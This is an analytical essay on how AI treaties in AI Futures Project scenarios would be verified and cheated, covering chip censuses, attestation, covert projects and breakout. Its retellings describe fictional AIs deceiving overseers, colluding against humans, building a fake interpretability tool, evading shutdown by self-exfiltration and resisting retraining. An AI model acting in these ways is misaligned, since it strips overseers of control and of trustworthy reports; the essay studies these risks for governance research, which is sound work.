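# Verification and cheating in the AI treaties that scenarios depict

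## What a treaty on AI would have to check

Since 2025, researchers have published several long scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence in which a treaty, usually between the United States and China, is central to the plot. These scenarios are detailed accounts of how events could unfold, with specific dates, quantities and decisions. In them, governments come to fear AI systems, or a rival's lead in building them, and agree to limit what each may build. Neither government has much reason to accept such limits unless it can check whether the other is keeping them. This checking is called verification. It has long been part of nuclear arms control but is new in AI, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, treats the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as a possible guide.

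### A forecast and a recommendation

Two of the scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 as a forecast. The announcement, *Our first project*, outlines a course in which AI agents arrive by 2026, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI) follows late that year. *AI 2027* describes how the scenario was written. The team started from the present, asked "what would happen next", wrote down the answer, and repeated this until the story ended. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. This produced a race that ends in AI takeover. They wrote a second branch afterwards to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises.

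The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, and his colleagues present it as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as slowing everything down. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

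A forecast can reasonably depict a treaty that is badly designed or that one side means to betray, since governments do sign such treaties. But if a treaty is part of a recommendation, it has to work, at least on paper, because the rest of the plan depends on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has gone beyond scenarios and drafted treaty text, with commentary, for a halt that would last until someone can build superintelligence safely.

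### Why the limits fall on chips

All three agreements rely on controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts measure the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

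AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. Compute is a physical asset, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it the easiest of the three to place under controls that outsiders can check. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy. A new training method may fit into a few pages of code, and a departing employee can carry a copy across a border. A government could delete its own copy in front of inspectors, but that would not show whether other copies exist.

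The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes a more detailed case for checking computing power. The most capable models take enormous amounts of computing to train, and by 2025 that amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. This computing requires large data centres, which leave physical traces. One country can deny chips to another, as export controls already do, but it cannot take back an idea. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed, and they can start counting at the factory because a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

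Ownership is concentrated too, so an agreement between only two countries could achieve a lot. The United States accounts for around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China for roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the first findings of a separate UN scientific panel.

Compute is still only a proxy for capability, which is what treaty-makers care about. Better algorithms draw more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling on FLOP allows more capable systems every year. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that this happens fast and that developers can spread one training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Gaming hardware also complicates a limit on compute, because the best consumer graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips. Negotiators can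 include those cards and intrude on a great many private owners, or exempt them and leave some AI work unmonitored. Electricity use would be a poor substitute measure because large power lines, though easy to spot, also supply aluminium smelters.

### Three questions about three data centres

Suppose a country called Norvia signs a treaty with a powerful rival. The treaty forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP without the rival's consent and obliges both countries to report every large data centre. Norvia reports three, along with what each one does. River has 100,000 H100-equivalents and trains permitted models, Port has 60,000 and runs chatbots for the public, and Hill has 40,000 and does scientific research. Each is now a declared site, a data centre whose existence and contents a party has reported and opened to checks.

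The rival's inspectors first need to know whether the three sites do only what Norvia has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech inspection in which visitors count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their buildings. These checks can show that 60,000 chips are in their racks at Port, but not whether the chips are answering the public's questions or training a forbidden model.

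To check what software a device runs, inspectors need evidence from the computations themselves. One candidate is attestation, in which a device makes a cryptographically signed statement about what it is and what software it runs. The device computes a short fingerprint of its software and signs it with a secret key that the device's owner cannot read. A remote inspector checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. This is reliable only if the key stays secret and the chip's maker is honest, and rivals may doubt both.

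The next check is whether the declared activity is allowed. Norvia could be truthful about River and still be in breach, for instance by reporting a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty's limit is lower. Checking a declared run against a FLOP limit is mostly arithmetic. Rules about what a model can do, such as a ban on models that help to design pathogens, are much harder to apply because someone has to test the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that outsiders could not reliably verify frontier systems using existing techniques for examining their inner workings.

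Inspectors would still have to determine whether Norvia has a fourth data centre. Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof as asymmetric. Norvia can show River to visitors in an afternoon, but no tour of River, Port and Hill can prove that it has no other sites. Inspectors can also count chips, since the supply is finite. If factory and customs records show that Norvia acquired 200,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors find 200,000, few would be left for a secret data centre.

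Records have margins of error, though. If the margin here is 5%, Norvia could have 10,000 extra chips and nobody could tell. If each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed at a precision common in training, they would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days. The error in the count therefore determines how large a secret project could go undetected if inspectors relied on the records alone.

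Real margins can be far wider. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. China might well declare chips it had hidden from American customs officers to a treaty partner, if it wanted to keep the deal. Still, an inspector who had only sales records and smuggling estimates would start out unsure about more than a million chips. Norvia could also rent computing capacity abroad, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions as a threat to schemes that track where hardware goes.

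A sensible cheater uses the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch misuse of River 95% of the time but find a hidden site only 30% of the time, Norvia builds the hidden site, and the treaty's effective detection rate is 30%. Norvia might also split a forbidden run, doing half at River under a false label and half on hidden chips, so that neither half looks large enough to matter.

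### Four ways to cheat

Misusing a declared site is the cheapest way to cheat, since the chips are already there. A crude cheat would train a forbidden model at Port and log the work as chatbot traffic. A more careful one would split the run into a thousand small jobs and scatter them among ordinary customers' work at all three sites. Harack and colleagues think that random checks would expose a major scheme like this, and a simple calculation supports them. If one job in a hundred is a fragment of the forbidden run, an inspector who opens 300 jobs at random has about a 95% chance of opening at least one fragment (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). This assumes that the inspector can recognise a fragment, which may be the harder part.

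A covert project is AI development hidden from the other parties, on chips that were never declared. The fourth data centre is an example, perhaps with those 10,000 chips inside a mountain. The project is slow because it has to stay small, but cameras and signed statements at River, Port and Hill would not reveal it. To find it, inspectors would have to rely on purchase records, satellite pictures, spies, or an employee who talks.

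Breakout means abandoning an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain a lead before the others can respond. In an open breakout, Norvia expels the inspectors one morning and turns all 200,000 declared chips to the forbidden run. Its rival would easily notice this, but would also have to decide and act within the breakout time, which is the time from the first violation until the violator's advantage can no longer be undone. At the speed assumed above, the run itself takes about two weeks, though Norvia would presumably need longer to turn a trained model into a lasting advantage. Harack and colleagues point out a similar logic in nuclear inspection, where the estimated time a state needs to build a weapon affects how often inspectors must check. If Norvia broke out secretly, it could start and finish the run between two monthly visits.

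A sham deal is an agreement whose stated terms conceal a different bargain or an intention to cheat. Norvia might sign only to slow its rival down, or the two governments might promise their publics a halt and privately agree to let each other carry on. In AI 2027, the hidden bargain is between AI systems. Inspections do little against sham deals because every item on the inspectors' list may check out. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements solely about intentions from their analysis because, they argue, a verifier can only check things with observable consequences.

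Whether a country can expect to gain by cheating depends on its chance of being caught and on how much it could win or lose. Let p be the chance that the other side catches a violation in time to undo it, G the cheat's gain from success and L the cheat's loss from failure. The cheat gains on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so to deter cheating p has to exceed G/(G + L). That threshold is 50% when the gain equals the loss and 99% when the gain is 99 times the loss. The second case is the worrying one for AI, since the scenario writers think the winner could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. A country with such a lead has little reason to fear penalties.

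No inspection offers certainty. US Secretary of State George Shultz, quoted by Harack and colleagues, testified in 1988 about a missile treaty with the Soviet Union that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He still thought the treaty was good enough. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol at all, and states accepted it partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. When a state would gain so little by cheating, a low chance of detection is tolerable. It is hard to imagine either power being as relaxed about superintelligence.

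### What an inspection gives away

States could respond by inspecting more closely, but the openness that reassures a rival can also make the host less safe. Harack and colleagues discuss this as the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's capabilities and weak points. Norvia's list of addresses would help anyone planning an air strike as much as it helps the treaty's inspectors. A close look at the computations in Port could expose users' private conversations, or the trained model itself, which a rival would want to copy. If Norvia's army uses Hill, the rival's engineers might read the army's plans.

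How much this hurts depends on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspection reveals beyond the point at issue, and what the rival's intelligence services already know. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, perhaps in part because satellites had left little to hide. A check that returned only "compliant" or "not compliant" would reveal almost nothing. One proposal is a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together. Agreed software would examine Norvia's models there and release only the verdict.

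That idea works better for declared sites than undeclared ones. Norvia can bring its declared models to a neutral building, but inspectors searching for an undeclared fourth data centre would have to ask to enter places that may have nothing to do with AI, including those the government least wants foreigners to see. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he was concerned they would expose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. If Norvia refused entry to a site, inspectors would not know whether it was protecting chips or something else.

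## AI 2027: a treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, American officials consider an arms-control agreement for AI in August 2027. They reason that big data centres are hard to miss and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But they would rather widen their lead, and Chinese overtures go nowhere. Human diplomats never conclude a treaty, but both endings include one between the two countries, devised by AI systems far more capable than any person. In both, the published terms hide a second, private bargain.

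In both treaties, the rival countries' AIs jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, which replaces them and enforces the deal from inside each country's own data centres. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project argues that this removes any need for trust or goodwill, because a government that cheated would have to fight its own computers as well as its rival's.

### The race ending

The race ending follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Agent-4 does most of the design work on its successor, Agent-5, and secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027 China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while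 they are winning, and the President agrees.

The first important deal comes in 2028, when Agent-5 and China's leading model, DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned, agree to support each other's interests against the humans without any human knowing. They want different things, but DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing, and both countries arm at enormous speed. The AIs therefore stoke the arms race that their treaty will later end, though AI 2027 does not say whether they planned this from the start.

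The governments reach their agreement in 2029, after much debate in which AIs assist both sides. The public learns that the two countries will stop the arms build-up and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The superintelligences propose the central clause, which replaces both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart with Consensus-1, an AI programmed to want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. International monitors watch as America ceremoniously replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips, and China follows a similar procedure.

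The race ending gives little detail about that hardware. In the slowdown ending, the chips are tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, and they can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. If the race ending uses the same design, which seems the natural reading, the chips stop either country from secretly going back to its old model and let inspectors confirm that neither has tried.

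The deal is a compromise only between the AIs, which did not want to fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both. According to a footnote, on the American side Consensus-1 serves Agent-5, and Agent-5 serves Agent-4, so the treaty's enforcer is partly working for a model that its developers think they replaced in 2027. With no rival left, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

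### Why every inspection passes

An inspector with perfect tools in an American data centre in 2029 would find that the old chips had been replaced and that the seals on the new ones were intact. Each chip would sign a statement of what it was running, and the software fingerprint would match that of Consensus-1. Colleagues in China would report the same. These findings would all be accurate. Neither government has hidden a data centre or broken a promise, so an inspectorate with ten times the staff would reach the same result.

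A fingerprint can confirm that the AI file on the chip is identical to the one both governments approved, but it doesn't reveal the AI's goals or what it will do once nobody can switch it off. The governments were deceived earlier, when they approved the file.

To catch it then, someone would have had to work out Consensus-1's goals from its design. AI 2027 does not describe how humans audited Consensus-1, but its footnotes on Agent-5 suggest how an audit would have gone. Agent-5 could give its overseers faked code, but it judges the risk of detection too high. The overseers can therefore read all of the real code, but they cannot understand it. Agent-5 also builds a fake interpretability tool, which is supposed to show what a model is thinking by examining its internal workings. The tool falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign, but it returns accurate results in every test case,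 so an engineer who tested it carefully on known cases would have concluded that it worked.

Mutual suspicion normally helps protect arms control agreements. An American inspector checks Russian missiles carefully because Russia might gain by hiding one, and either country would be eager to find a flaw in a device that the other had helped to build. In AI 2027, by 2029 only the AIs understand the treaty AI's design well enough to find such flaws, so each government presumably relies on its own AI to detect anything the other side has slipped in. But both AIs aim to keep the flaw in place, so the second AI's approval provides no assurance beyond the first's.

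Watching how Consensus-1 behaves does not help either. It cares a great deal about succeeding and gains by consolidating power, so it waits unusually long before turning on people. Meanwhile, diseases disappear, poverty ends, and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. To most of them, alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, appears to be solved.

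### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a new line of models, starting with ones whose reasoning people can read. This line leads to the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028.

By December 2027 engineers in both countries are already working on ways to enforce a deal. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. They reach no agreement, and the United States instead tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant mechanisms, including location tracking.

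At a summit in June 2028, the Americans try to check whether China's AI, DeepCent-2, is aligned, which hardware inspections can't show. The American AI, Safer-4, suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be. American diplomats say they can prove it if China hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Chinese suspect a trick and decline. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 has designed and that China can run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the conversation makes no further progress.

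A month later, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling its Chinese overseers. It admits that it is completely misaligned, in a form it could deny if Beijing found out, which a footnote suggests could be euphemisms planted in public documents. The two AIs quickly divide up the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 because its side is stronger. In exchange for an extra few percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

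Neither AI trusts the other, so they write a decoy treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce it and bind them both. Consensus-1 must put upholding the terms, which secretly include the division of space, above any later order or attempt to retrain it. The AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Factories start switching to these chips in August 2028, and the two countries replace their old chips in step while monitors confirm the progress.

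Either country could hide a data centre, but once most of that country's infrastructure runs Consensus-1, the AI is required to find the hidden site, so inspectors do not have to find every chip. Open defection also becomes harder. In the AI Futures Project's example, a country that defects when 30% of the replacement is complete would have to fight that 30% of its own computers and all of its rival's at the same time.

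The example works best for countries of equal size. Suppose, crudely, that strength is proportional to compute and each country has 100 units. A country that defects when 30% of its chips run Consensus-1 keeps 70 units and faces 130. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has about five times as much compute as DeepCent, because the President has used emergency powers to sell it most of the other American companies' chips. If the United States has 500 units to China's 100 and defects at the same point, it keeps 350 and faces only 250. It keeps its advantage until 40% of its chips run Consensus-1. In October 2028 the new chips are only "a significant minority" of the total, so the treaty may not yet bind the stronger party. A footnote partly answers this problem. The two sides can replace the most important chips first, so that even an early defector would lose a lot. The United States also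 has little reason to defect from a deal that gives it most of space.

DeepCent-2 gives Beijing the decoy story and conceals both its goals and the division of space. Safer-4 accurately reports its whole conversation with DeepCent-2 to the White House, which tells neither China nor the American public. The American public celebrates the treaty. Another footnote says the Americans could not use an advanced lie detector to convince Beijing of the truth, because China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might sabotage one of their own. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China. Chinese AI systems sabotage the government's effort to suppress them, and the government falls.

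Both endings use the same enforcer, Consensus-1, with much the same hardware and monitoring, but they differ in whether either side's AI is trustworthy. In the race ending neither is, and both governments sign a treaty they do not understand. In the slowdown ending Safer-4 is loyal to its American overseers, so the US government knows the real terms before it signs, while China's leaders are as badly off as both governments were in the race ending. Consensus-1 protects a country only if that country's own AI is honest with it, and honesty is hard to judge from outside. DeepCent-2 has produced a great deal of convincing evidence that it can be trusted. The Americans have a good safety case for Safer-4 (a structured argument that a system is safe), but AIs wrote most of it, and OpenBrain's researchers know that if they are wrong they will find out too late.

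### What the story takes for granted

AI 2027 treats the jointly designed AI as the easier half of the scheme. It says that building one is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences, since anyone who can make such a system follow a company's specification can make it follow a treaty. That seems right, but it means that the treaty cannot help countries while alignment is unsolved, which is when they would most want one. In the race ending, the AIs can make binding promises to each other because they have learned to control the goals of their successors. The humans have not learned to do this, so they cannot check any promise made to them.

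AI 2027 treats replacing the chips as the trickier half and says it takes "several months", but gives no calculation for this. By late 2025 in the story, OpenBrain alone owns the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, and it expects to at least double that during 2026. Replacing the whole stock of two countries would mean designing a new chip, converting the factories, and then making and installing many millions of units. Superintelligences direct the work in the scenario, and AI 2027 assumes elsewhere that this speeds up the conversion of industry about fivefold compared with the Second World War, though it calls that figure a guess.

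AI 2027 also doesn't explain why either country should trust the factories. By May 2028, AIs are watching factory workers through cameras and telling them exactly how to install each piece of equipment. If the same arrangement holds in the chip plants, the systems that the treaty is meant to bind are supervising production of the chips that enforce it. TSMC's plants in Taiwan make more than 80% of American AI chips in the story, and China was preparing to invade Taiwan a few months before the deal. Someone would have to show Beijing that the finished chips match the agreed design and contain nothing extra, but the scenario leaves out who does this and how.

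The third assumption is that people can audit a superintelligent design. In the slowdown ending, human researchers cannot keep up with Safer-4, let alone with Consensus-1, which Safer-4 designs jointly with a hostile AI. The White House accepts Consensus-1 because Safer-4 vouches for it.

An appendix on verification is more specific about hardware. It covers hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or restrict how the chip is used. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other, and the mechanisms would report what the chips were doing. Because a chip's owner could physically corrupt the mechanism, the appendix borrows a remedy from FlexHEG, a 2024 research proposal to enclose the chip and its monitor in a secure box that checks whether the chip is complying with agreed rules. Each side would also have to help design the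 mechanisms, supervise their installation in the other's data centres and send regular inspectors to look for tampering. "Overall, the AIs seem confident" that such a scheme could work, according to AI 2027, so the assurance within the story comes from the systems that the hardware is supposed to restrain.

Secure hardware also fails in the same story. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 even though its servers use Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret from whoever operates the machine. In the original text, an insider's administrator credentials are enough to get past it. In a later revision by the AI Futures Project, the thieves extract the encryption keys through a side channel, inferring them from a chip's timing or physical behaviour. Attackers would have far more time with treaty chips, since each country would permanently possess its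 own.

The appendix compares the mechanisms with simpler options. Spies and satellites are the easiest to fool. Switching off every chip is the easiest to verify, because inspectors only have to see that the machines are off, but it is extremely expensive, and both sides would assume that the other had kept a few clusters running. AI 2027 suggests that this might be tolerable for a while, because a hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier compute could do research only about 5% as fast. But in February 2028 OpenBrain's AIs are making algorithmic progress 200 times as fast as human researchers would on their own. At 5% of that speed, a cheat would still move at ten times the human pace and make nearly a year of ordinary progress every five weeks. AI 2027 concedes that in the long run a shutdown would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. It prefers monitored chips partly for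 this reason, since big data centres that keep working under supervision can outpace small secret ones.

The AI Futures Project does not defend the slowdown ending as a plan. It says the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and depends on luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. Daniel Kokotajlo later pointed to one piece of that luck as a flaw, which is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when OpenBrain decides to shut it down. He thinks Agent-4 would more realistically find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping.

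### The 2026 follow-up: three AIs settle

That possibility is the starting point for a sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Its author, credited as Steven, had help from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*. The two main changes are that OpenBrain now has two close American competitors, which merge to develop a mostly aligned model called Elara-3, and that Agent-4 fights back.

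Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. In China it meets Deep-1, DeepCent's misaligned model, and in October 2027 the two join forces in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both spread through DeepCent's research. Nothing enforces this arrangement. Each would gain by cooperating while that was useful and then betraying the other, but neither is ever able to seize power alone, a situation the author calls continued interdependence.

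The US government orders Agent-4 shut down, and Agent-4 responds by releasing its weights on the internet and offering its services to governments that fear American dominance. The United States counters by setting aside 15% of its AI compute for governments that let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint", and it opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors in return. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. The inspections depend on a method for recognising a model that is trying to avoid recognition, and according to a footnote, such a method might well not exist by then.

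By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the upgraded Deep-1, control enough weapons to do terrible damage, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and Elara-3 is about to pull ahead of them. They contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for a share of everything else. The three agree to give 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 get three-quarters despite being weaker because they consider a war less bad than Elara-3 does. Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a small but certain share to the risk of losing everything.

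The three AIs cannot rely on interdependence to keep this second bargain, because Elara-3 could soon become superintelligent and dispose of the other two or, less probably, the other two could acquire decisive superweapons. They therefore turn to Consensus-1, which will enforce a public arms-control treaty and, in secret, the division of space. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the chips take nearly a year to make in this scenario, compared with several months in *AI 2027*.

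At the start of 2028, before the first treaty chips arrive, the signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them for training. Inspectors from several countries are stationed in the data centres that stay open. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips, which they hope amount to less than 5% of all AI compute. Even a hidden stock of that size would be a serious problem, because it would equal half of the compute still running legally and, with its cables intact, could be the only large cluster in the world able to train a model. By spring, tamper-resistant devices on the servers can confirm that nobody is training, the data centres begin to reopen, and the first treaty chips arrive. Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of the year.

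Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments they work with only about the arms-control treaty. According to the author, the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, but many world leaders are wrong to trust it and suffer for it later. Those leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they cannot get credible commitments from systems so much cleverer than themselves, and their main alternative is war. The AIs themselves are fairly certain, but not sure, that they succeeded in building the bargain into Consensus-1's goals.

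The AI Futures Project does not present this outcome as especially likely. The author says that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that the version in which it holds was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. A reader commenting below the scenario argued that the American government and public would barely react to the early warnings that start the plot.

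The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author returned to *AI 2027*'s solution and could not tell whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something real about how such rivals would have to settle. According to a footnote, the interim checks used in the months before the new chips arrive work in the story only because people had invested in them beforehand.

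## AI 2040: counting the chips and monitoring the data centres

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make their deal around 2029, before any AI is capable enough to design an enforcer like Consensus-1. People therefore have to check compliance using audits, sales records and monitoring devices. The story starts in much the same world as AI 2027. AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, a run of alarming incidents convinces the government that it is losing control, and the president offers China a joint system of regulation.

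Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that such a deal has to be "trustless", meaning that each country must gain from it even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate the existing chips and move both old and new chips into data centres that each side can audit. Each country regulates its own companies, rather than a world regulator doing so, and everyone can verify what the others are doing, as Daniel Kokotajlo outlines in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026.

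### From the factory to the whitesite

Alexander considers new chips the easy part. Only a few companies design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. He thinks Washington and Beijing have enough control over these firms, including TSMC in Taiwan, to decide who they sell to. The governments order the firms to supply only licensed buyers, and both countries send auditors into the factories to see where the chips go. AI 2027, by contrast, did not say who would monitor the factories that made its treaty chips.

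Alexander says that something like this is already in place, and that the deal merely tightens it and lets both countries take part in the auditing. Joint auditing is a bigger change than he implies. The United States now uses export controls to keep chips away from China. Under Plan A, Chinese auditors would help check where TSMC's chips went, and American auditors would do the same for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

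Governments next take a census of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and governments trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the census would locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that could supply a secret project.

The 98.5% figure comes from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. A reader quotes the underlying estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions by one of the scenario's authors. According to that estimate, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80% interval, so the 98.5% is near its pessimistic end, but the estimate also assumes that the American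 government carries out the plan's policies competently. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of about 99% for a different quantity, the share of AI compute in large data centres that a country could declare.

Sales records have not always shown where chips ended up. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them, and Epoch AI infers the rest from smuggling that left no public evidence. The chipmaker's records would presumably show a respectable buyer for each of those chips.

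Chips smuggled in earlier years matter less by 2029 because the world total has grown so much. The scenario assumes roughly 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of that year, so 660,000 smuggled ones would be about a third of 1%. Even Epoch's upper figure of 1.6 million would fit within the untraced 1.5%. Smuggling would be a serious problem for the census if it had grown as fast as the legal trade. The census would also need a way to account for worn-out chips, since a country could report working chips as scrap unless an auditor saw them destroyed.

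The governments then move the chips they have found into licensed data centres, which the plan calls whitesites. Auditors from the other country may inspect these sites. Rival powers also install monitoring devices in each other's buildings, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a 2026 essay on the plan. The auditors check that the devices are in place and that nobody has tampered with them.

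Plan A makes research public, so the devices in a research cluster have to check that the work under way is the work the company has disclosed. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and the devices there have to check that the machines are only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would convert existing data centres to inference only, and tools for auditing a site without exposing private data.

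### One to two years, and a few billion dollars

Alexander, citing the scenario's verification supplement, describes the monitoring equipment as "very-near-future technology" that would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the field but also has some stake in the idea. Harack and colleagues were a little more cautious in 2025, and thought that with a serious effort governments could verify what data centres were doing within a few years. A later section covers how much of the equipment exists today.

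A delay of one or two years matters because the scenario's deal begins only about a year before AI can fully automate coding. *Additional research for Plan A* says that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after that point, when an intelligence explosion is already well under way. If engineers began work on the devices only when the treaty was signed, they might finish too late, so someone would have to pay for the development before the two governments had agreed to anything.

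Otherwise the countries would need a cruder arrangement at first. The blog Planned Obsolescence, which published *Total research transparency would be nice*, says the plan begins with a hasty stopgap deal and builds up to a sturdier one. Readers discussing the plan with its authors describe the opening stage as a temporary full shutdown. Inspectors could at least check a shutdown with crude methods.

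*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians ...* goes further and argues that nobody needs to wait for new devices. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs and code. These inspections could start as soon as politicians wanted them, but they would expose far more than a well-designed device would, which is why engineers want the devices.

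Money looks like a smaller obstacle. 80,000 Hours puts the first batch of hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1%, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. An outside estimate, from nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, is slightly higher. Tapping the optical links inside a data centre with devices that copy traffic without interrupting it would cost about 0.2–1.5% of the total up front, or $20 million to $150 million in the same example.

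The two ranges overlap, but the second covers only the taps, so a full set of monitoring equipment could cost more than the AI Futures Project expects. nacicankaya also thinks the traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full. Inspectors would probably have to start gradually and take random samples, so the checks would be probabilistic.

### More chips, slower algorithms

Plan A allows AI to keep improving. The two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment and other problems. Companies keep training and selling models throughout, and the stock of chips keeps growing. The deal holds back algorithmic progress and, above all, bans an intelligence explosion.

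Although chips are much easier to count than ideas, *Additional research for Plan A* explains this choice on the grounds that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute doesn't.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a project's strength is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that the legal labs have 100 times as much compute as a secret project using the same published methods. If the labs become ten times stronger by finding better algorithms, the secret project can copy those algorithms and become ten times stronger too, so the labs keep a 100-fold lead. If the labs instead install ten times as many chips, their lead grows to 1,000-fold.

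The census also works better if algorithms improve slowly. It is useful only while training a dangerous AI takes more chips than a country can easily hide, and every improvement in algorithms lowers the number needed. Alexander points out that if a university's computers were enough, anyone could be hiding that many, and no deal would be possible without trust.

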